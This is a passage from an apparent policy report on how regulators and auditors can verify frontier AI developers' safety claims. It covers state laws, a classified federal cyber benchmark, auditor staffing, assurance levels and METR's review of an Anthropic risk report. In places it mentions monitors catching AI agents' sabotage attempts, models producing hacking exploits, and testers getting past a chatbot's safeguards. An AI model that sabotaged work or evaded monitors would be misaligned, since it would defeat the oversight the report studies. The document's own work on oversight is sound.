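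The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so what it can establish depends on what the company has promised. Suppose a framework commits the company to testing every new model in a trial with at least 100 novices, and to adding safeguards if the model raises their success rate by 25 percentage points. An auditor can check the number of participants, recalculate the result and see whether the company added any safeguards it required. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has little to check. A clean audit would show that the company kept its commitments, but not that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

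Yearly audits are also slow compared with model releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so an auditor examining that year would have spent part of the time on models that customers no longer used.

Companies can redact confidential material from the documents they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Investigators could then compare it with the public version if they later suspect that a company hid a problem. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers clarified the protection of proprietary information, auditors' qualifications and the scope of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Lawmakers also delayed the audits by a year.

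All three laws exclude some harms from "catastrophic risk". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists harm from information that is already public in much the same form, and harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. The second exclusion could be hard to apply. For example, Trajectory Labs got working exploits from Fable 5.1 only after adding a weaker model, and lawyers could dispute how much each model contributed.

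The fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion. The state laws probably depend more on the threat to a company's reputation, and on customers who would hesitate to buy from a developer that had failed an audit.

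### A secret threshold for cyber capability

The federal government has tried setting a threshold by capability instead of compute. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

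The order also calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order requires protection for the developer's intellectual property and confidential information. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

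An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, similar to the longer outside assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe. That should be enough if the tests are ready in advance, but not if the agencies have to design new ones for each model.

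A capability threshold can cover a dangerous model even if it was trained with very little compute, and it doesn't cover a large model with no unusual hacking skill. The agencies can also make the benchmark harder as models improve.

The drawback of a classified benchmark is that developers can't predict how their models will be classed. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows before it starts that the model will be above the European compute threshold and below the Californian one, but it can't predict the result of a test it has never seen. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He adds that a developer that declines to join the programme can still be given the label.

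The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't entitle developers to see them, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 52%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such tasks could easily be below the threshold. A developer who knew the score could ask for more tests or point out a faulty task. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer can at least present arguments against its classification.

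The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* suggests that detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train their models on the tasks if they were public. And if a task used an unfixed flaw in real software, publishing it would put that software's users at risk.

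These reasons justify hiding the tasks, but not everything else. OpenAI publishes its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and AISI described its Zero Energy network and the test conditions without giving attackers a way into real systems. The NSA could publish its threshold in words, the tools and amount of computing power it gives models, and its margin of error. It could also publish a hash of the benchmark before testing, so a reviewer with a security clearance could later confirm it had used the same tasks for every company.

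In August, the White House said it had finished the framework but didn't publish it. Five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The framework reportedly excludes open models. That is hard to justify if they are nearly as good at hacking as closed models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

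A mistaken designation may do harm even though the label imposes no duty by itself. Campus Technology points out that the government can put pressure on companies through contracts, research funding and export controls. The government also has stronger tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that turns down a voluntary review may therefore worry about what the government will do next.

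### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

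1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

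The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had checked anything.

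Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give an audit team months of access to its training records, another could give a short list of questions to the consultants who had designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from formal requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions, published the same month, could fill much of this gap.

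The third layer also doesn't directly check capability claims. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software works without testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon. If a company ignores the accord, the other signatories and the White House can only criticise it or pressure it in other ways.

### Which claims a company must prove

Consumer law covers some claims that AI laws don't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand evidence for factual claims in advertising. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and ordered the company to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC could use the same power against a developer that advertised a benchmark score its product couldn't reach.

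| Claim | Who can demand proof | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the European market can't help a novice make a weapon | The European Commission, through documents and its own tests | It must have grounds under the Act |
| A model used less than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, through documents | Disputes over what to count |
| The company followed its own safety framework | An auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | The framework may promise little |
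| The product achieves the performance in its advertising | The FTC | It acts in few cases, usually after the claim has spread |
| An unreleased model is below a dangerous cyber threshold | Nobody in the United States under Executive Order 14409; disputed in the EU | The developer can decline to give access |
| AI has not yet doubled the pace of the company's research | No authority has a clear power | The evidence is mostly internal |
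| The controls promised in the White House accord work | Nobody | The accord has no legal force |

The first four claims concern products on the market or promises that a company has published. The others mostly concern what happens inside the company, where the summer's incidents began. To verify those, outsiders still depend on agreements like METR's with Anthropic, which a company can end. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, they will show whether European law can compel companies to provide the same evidence.

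## The staff, skills and facilities a regulator needs

A regulator needs people and equipment to use its legal powers. The European Commission, for instance, can demand a model's weights, but it then needs secure storage for them and engineers who can run them. How many people a regulator needs depends on how much of the work it does itself.

### Five tasks

A regulator can pay others to run a test, but it can't outsource all of its judgement. Its own staff must be able to do some minimum part of each task, or they will end up accepting whatever explanation the company gives.

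| Task | Skills | The least the regulator's own staff must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | Biology, chemistry or security, depending on the danger; machine learning; law | Say what an attacker can already do without the model, and which test result would cross the line |
| Commission a test | Machine learning engineering, contract law | List the conditions that change a score, such as the model version, filters, tools and computing allowance |
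| Check an evaluator's work | Statistics, machine learning engineering, audit | Recalculate the margin of error and read a random sample of raw transcripts |
| Judge a claim of secrecy | Security, machine learning, trade secrets law | Know what other developers have already published, and so what a withheld passage would add |
| Act on a result | Law, audit, the relevant science | Choose a remedy that fits the danger, and confirm that the company has applied it |

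Meeting these minimums takes much less work than running a test from scratch. Suppose an evaluator has graded 500 attempts at a biology task and got a tenth of the grades wrong. A biologist who reads 30 randomly chosen transcripts has a 96% chance of coming across at least one that was misgraded, and can finish in a day or two. A lawyer reading the same transcripts would probably miss the errors.

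Setting a threshold was easier when compute was a good guide to capability, because a regulator could use FLOP and needed only arithmetic. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected that once that period ended, more companies would reach the frontier with more varied methods, so regulators would need more expertise. A handful of companies still lead, so the number to watch has grown less than Caputo expected, but a regulator that sets its threshold by capability still needs specialists.

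The mix of skills also depends on who does the testing. Stein and colleagues report that technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which directly assesses complex products such as medical devices. Regulators that mainly oversee private auditors can employ more generalists. For AI, Stein and colleagues estimate that a demanding test for a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and that a jurisdiction the size of the United States may need hundreds of auditing staff. They call these figures rough approximations, and they scaled them to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, an amount that Anthropic alone now spends on computing in about eight months.

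### What public institutes have

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the public bodies. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI but did not specify the period it would cover. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

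The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress allocated it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for more. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has requested $28 million for 2027. That money was uncertain on 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still only a draft.

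The American salary in the table below comes from a cost model by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and the centre can pay some senior researchers more.

| | Money | Pay for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, about $88 million | Up to £145,000, about $195,000 |
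| US centre | $10 million in 2026 | Up to about $195,000 |
| METR | About $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026 | $286,000 to $503,000 in one advertisement |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | AI companies have offered some specialists packages worth millions |

Anthropic spends as much on computing in about 19 hours as the British institute's entire budget for a year, and it spends the American centre's annual budget in a little over two. The gap in pay matters more for hiring. The most either government ordinarily pays is about two thirds of the lowest salary in an advertisement from METR, a nonprofit. The British institute has still recruited well, partly because people want to do the work, but some of its staff call working there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay for long.

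The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. The office also promotes European AI research and industry, so only some of them supervise frontier models. Its scientific panel can have up to 60 independent experts, who advise part-time. If all 60 worked 20 days a year, they would do about as much work as six full-time employees. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

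New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The new office can learn from colleagues there how to examine a company and write an enforcement order, but few of them have probably tested a language model. The law isn't in force yet, so the office has no record to judge.

### Computing and secure rooms

Testing a model through the developer's interface takes very little computing on the regulator's side. Holding the weights and running the model itself takes much more. A model with 1.2 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills 1,200 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the regulator would need at least two servers, and realistically three, to leave enough memory for running the model. Fine-tuning could take several times as much. The British institute can do this because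 it has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, although it shares those machines with other users.

The servers also need a room cut off from the internet and staff with security clearance to run them. A regulator isn't secure just because it is part of a government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham described evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November. A regulator that can't match a developer's security should leave the weights where they are and send its staff to work on the developer's premises.

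### What the first American team lacked

Jake Taylor helped to set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) thinks one part of it, a consortium of more than 200 organisations, went well. Its members developed shared norms on subjects such as child safety and biodefence, and these norms spread through the industry.

Taylor thinks the evaluators should have worked inside the leading companies or alongside them, but the small team had neither the money nor the access. Taylor compares this with chipmaking. A manufacturer that tests a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line can tell that it has failed, but measuring at every step would also reveal which step went wrong in time to correct it.

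Taylor now runs Axiomatic AI, which is developing AI to produce "trusted outcomes". The article calls for public testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks, and for federal agencies to require evidence from such tests when they buy AI. Both could benefit Taylor's business. The account of 2023 is easier to trust because it describes a failure of a team Taylor helped create. It also implies that a larger budget alone would not have been enough, since money could not have given the team access to a company that didn't want it there.

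### Build, contract, accredit or borrow

| | Cost to the regulator | Speed | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a testing institute | $26 million to $84 million a year in IFP's American estimate | A year or more to recruit a full team | Strong against developers, weak against ministers | It loses its leaders, its budget or its freedom to publish |
| Contract evaluators | A fee for each project | Weeks or months | Depends on what else the evaluator earns from developers | The expertise leaves with the contractor |
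| Accredit private auditors | Low, if developers pay for audits | Slow until standards exist, then quick | Weak if developers choose their auditors | Auditors become lenient and the regulator can't tell |
| Borrow staff from other agencies | Mostly salaries | Weeks | Strong against developers, but staff may put their home agency first | The agency recalls them in a crisis |

IFP estimated the cost of the first option from the American centre's official tasks. It allows about $350,000 a year for each post, including overheads, and adds 10% for other costs. It then adds 10% of that total for contracting and 8% for computing. At those rates, $26 million pays for about 57 people and $84 million for about 185. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and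 Innovation*.

Even the larger estimate may be too low. IFP assumes most of the engineering comes early because a finished set of tests can last for many years before needing major updates. Recent experience doesn't support that. METR's enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated by February 2026, and two models had already beaten the British institute's hardest network when the institute first published results from it.

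The American centre also shows how politics can weaken a public institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, the next director, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In June, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) referred to reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

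The centre still publishes a little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But if the centre publishes findings about foreign models and withholds those about American ones, outsiders can't use its work to check American companies' claims. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill in June. The bill would give the centre a firmer basis in law. To protect its independence as well, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings.

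Contracting is quicker and suits work that a regulator needs only occasionally, such as FAR.AI's manipulation tests for the European AI Office. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved experts under standing agreements, so that a regulator doesn't have to run a new tender for each model. The regulator should also require contractors to hand over their test code and transcripts. Otherwise it will pay for the same expertise again next year and be unable to check the new results against the old ones.

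Some in the industry prefer a version of the third option. Taylor describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. The leading AI companies would pay for the body and volunteer models for it to test up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Relying on volunteered models is a bigger weakness than the industry funding, because a company could withhold the model that most needed testing.

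Accreditation works better once someone has established what a good test looks like. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, healthcare and several other industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. A regulator that starts with accreditation has to write the standards without that experience.

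Borrowed staff are most valuable for weapons expertise, because defence and energy agencies already employ cleared specialists and run secure laboratories. IFP calls temporary assignments a stopgap that wouldn't sustain even its smaller version of the centre. For most countries, it probably makes sense to hire a small permanent team first, then borrow the weapons specialists, contract out the large tests, and accredit private auditors later.

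### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to this programme, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

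Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had understood too little about the system to assess it independently. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it.

The FAA failed because it no longer knew enough about this particular system to ask the right question, and it relied on Boeing to mention the change. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, since flying had become very safe over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal. Stein and colleagues even place aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in auditing. An AI regulator faces the same danger of missing a change if a developer retrains a model or weakens a filter after the evaluator has finished. It should require developers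 to report such changes, and have its own engineers decide which ones call for a new test.

### Can governments keep pace?

Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that how fast AI moves compared with governments "keeps me up at night". Many people go further and conclude that no public body can keep up.

The institute's testing record contradicts that. Because Anthropic had given it access to Claude Mythos, the institute could publish its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Companies can be slow too. According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the summer's intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

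Tests are harder to build at that speed. The Zero Energy network, for example, took five months. Governments can also be slow to share access among their agencies. IFP notes that the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release.

The institute also sees less of what happens inside companies. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, while AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies describe their general approach but withhold the details. Those details are becoming more important. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes a letter of 29 November in which the institute reports evidence that companies' use of AI to build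 their next models is accelerating development.

The same letter warns of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and finds no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Hiring more government staff would only partly help, because the companies don't have that proof either. For three years, one well-funded institute has kept up with the narrower task of testing finished models. The American centre has fallen behind, in large part because of its budget and turnover of directors.

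### A staffing plan for a small regulator

In this illustrative plan, the workloads and fees are assumptions, and the staff and computing costs follow IFP's rates. The regulator expects three major model releases a year and has 25 working days to review each one. It hires evaluators to run the main tests and does the rest itself.

| Work on each release | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Decide which claims and thresholds matter | 15 |
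| Agree the test conditions and contract | 20 |
| Observe the tests and rerun a sample | 60 |
| Check the evaluator's statistics and transcripts | 40 |
| Rule on redactions | 15 |
| Decide what to do and write it up | 30 |
| **Total before the decision** | **180** |
| Follow up after release | 40 |

Three releases take 660 person-days a year, little more than three people's work at 200 days each, but finishing a review on time takes more people. Fitting 180 person-days into 25 working days takes just over seven people, and two reviews at once would take more than 14. If the releases come at random times, there is a 47% chance each year that at least two reviews will overlap.

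The regulator therefore employs ten people and arranges to borrow five more for up to two months a year:

| Post | Number | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 3 | Test conditions, elicitation and reruns |
| Security specialist | 2 | Hacking tests, and the regulator's own defences |
| Statistician | 1 | Sample sizes and margins of error |
| Biologist or chemist | 1 | Weapons thresholds and transcripts |
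| Auditor | 1 | Company records and follow-up |
| Lawyer | 1 | Contracts, redactions and enforcement |
| Head of the team | 1 | Decisions and relations with evaluators |

Between reviews, they practise on models with downloadable weights, update the thresholds and investigate incidents.

| Annual cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Ten permanent staff, with 10% for other overheads | 3.85 |
| Evaluators, at $600,000 a release | 1.80 |
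| Secure room and equipment | 0.50 |
| Computing | 0.31 |
| Five borrowed staff for two months | 0.29 |
| **Total** | **6.75** |

The computing budget would cover renting two eight-chip servers all year at $2 per chip-hour. That is enough to rerun samples and study open models, but not to build the regulator's own cyber range or run a large trial with novices. The regulator would have to share those with a bigger institute.

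The plan's weakest point is that four specialist posts (statistician, scientist, auditor and lawyer) have only one person each. If each post has a 20% chance of falling vacant in a given year, the regulator has a 59% chance of losing at least one of the four that year. The regulator should keep a named replacement on contract for each post, and have that person work on at least one review a year so that they already know the job.

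## Judging a verification report

Most people who rely on a verification see only the finished report, not the transcripts or logs behind it, and must judge from it how much the evaluator established. A finding of "no dangerous ability" could follow three weeks of questioning a model through its interface or three years of monitoring inside the company, and it deserves much more confidence in the second case.

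### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence in a conclusion. It depends on what the auditors checked and what they took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Could the company deceive them? | Feasibility as of January 2026, and cost |
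|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, through its interface, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Yes | Achievable, with early pilots done; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months, with grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Yes, if it hides things carefully | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
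| AAL-3, high | Any model, system or decision, for years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Only with extremely sophisticated methods | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the chips, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Not on anything significant | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

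The largest practical difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they are likely to miss fraud. If a company secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, AAL-2 auditors could rerun the company's tests on the declared model, confirm every figure and never learn that the other one exists. At AAL-3, they would have complete records of the company's computing and should notice a large undeclared training run, though finding a small one would take AAL-4.

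Brundage and colleagues wanted frontier developers in general to begin at AAL-1, and the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. They considered the two higher levels infeasible at the time, and their dates for those levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. For a leading company, reaching AAL-2 depends more on its consent, agreed methods and ways to protect its secrets than on money.

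A high AAL means the conclusion is probably correct, not that the model is safe. Auditors could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a report doesn't give a level, the reader can estimate one by finding the least-checked assumption the conclusion depends on. A finding that depends on a test log nobody outside the company verified won't rise above AAL-1, even if the auditors spend six months on interviews.

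### What the evaluator should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, partly to identify which criteria developers would find hard to meet.

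The same scoring method works for a broader checklist. An evaluator checking any capability claim should state:

1. The exact claim, and what result would have counted against it.
2. The model version, with its filters, tools and settings.
3. What the evaluator could see, and what the company refused to show.
4. How long the work took, and how many people did it.
5. How the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, and what they spent on each attempt.
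6. The results, with the number of attempts and the margin of error.
7. Any evidence that points the other way, including disagreement within the team.
8. Who could redact the report or block its publication, and whether any conclusion depends on missing material.
9. Who paid, including in free credits, and what other business the two sides have.
10. The changes that would make the conclusion out of date.

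The total score can mislead because the items aren't equally important. If a report includes nine of the ten items but omits the model version, readers can't tell which version the other nine describe. A high score also means only that the evaluator described the work clearly, and the work may still be poor.

A candid evaluator often gives readers reasons to be less confident. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Readers can infer that the review tests Anthropic's reasoning much more thoroughly than its factual claims.

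Contrary evidence matters most when a report has a memorable headline number. METR's headline in November was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff had said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reported this figure but treated it as very loose evidence. It also measures something different from the pace of model improvement, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for training runs to finish.

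Cotra, who works at METR, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Evaluators therefore need to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Publication also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. METR tried to meet this standard when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't fully succeed. It published an account of its methods, but not its prompts or code.

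Evaluators seem most likely to neglect the last item, expiry. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For a finding that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, the conditions might be:

- The developer hasn't trained the model further, given it new tools or weakened its filters.
- Nobody has published a method that substantially improves its performance on similar tasks.
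- Less than six months have passed.

The second condition is there because a model can become more dangerous when users find better ways to prompt it, even if its developer changes nothing.

A finding can also cover models that don't exist yet. In the risk report that METR (2025) examined, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the work for trivial updates, but the limits have to be measurable. An outsider can check a limit such as "no more than two points higher on a named index, with the same tools and filters", but if the scope is "broadly similar models", the company decides which models qualify.

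### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of a company or system as representative of the whole. A reader can make this error even when every sentence in a verification report is true.

The evaluator may not have examined the riskiest model. In a review published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but only for the models that existed on 15 July. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos and Fable in September, so anyone who applied the review's conclusion to Anthropic's current models would have been relying on 16-week-old evidence.

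The company may also run a model with settings that differ from those tested. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's August disclosure that its filters for blocking questions about biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict. An outside tester using the public product could have correctly found that its filters worked without learning about the contractors' version. To find this kind of gap, an auditor has to list every route by which people reach the model and check the settings on each.

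Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that a company's monitor flags 90% of AI agents' sabotage attempts. That figure measures only the monitor's detection rate. If staff get to only half of the flagged cases before any damage is done, the company stops 45% of attempts. The parts can also be two models. Trajectory Labs, for example, got working exploits from Fable 5.1 only after adding a weaker model.

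A threshold can also change between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who compares "below the threshold" in the February and August reports has to check whether both mean the same threshold.

### Reading one report in full

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a good example because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

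Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also argued that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, so the risk in those fields was very low too.

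Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low, because the results would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

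Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, which could have biased the results downwards. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also criticised the wording of the survey, in which Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

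METR graded five of Anthropic's claims separately. These three carry most of the argument:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

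METR doubted the second claim because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. METR accepted the final conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests had found that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to pose the danger, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence.

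The review covers most of the checklist. METR worked on it from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Besides the documents described earlier, METR saw the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and discussed this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much evidence out of the public report. METR took no payment, which is its policy for all such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

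The scope of METR's May review is clear but narrow. METR excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that had already completed AISI's 32-step attack by then. It also left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

METR wrote two versions of the review and recommends the original. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, so it recorded no problems with how the evidence was presented. METR explains in an appendix that Anthropic had overstated its most important result, but anyone who reads only the updated version's main findings will miss this.

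The review probably reaches AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. METR saw more internal documents than that level requires, and its earlier tests of Opus 4.6 gave it an independent check on the model. But METR saw only summaries of what Anthropic had discussed with the five employees, while AAL-2 auditors would rely mainly on direct evidence. METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have withheld that information, and the review would then have omitted the criticism.

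### How a regulator, a customer and a rival should respond

A regulator has no reason to restrict Opus 4.6 based on this review, but does have reason to demand better evidence about the next model, because a decision about an unreleased model can't rely on months of public use. METR's recommendations list what to ask for, including a larger survey with an answer such as "below 1%" and measurements of how quickly the company's training methods are becoming more efficient. The regulator should also not treat the May verdict as lasting reassurance about Anthropic, because by November METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

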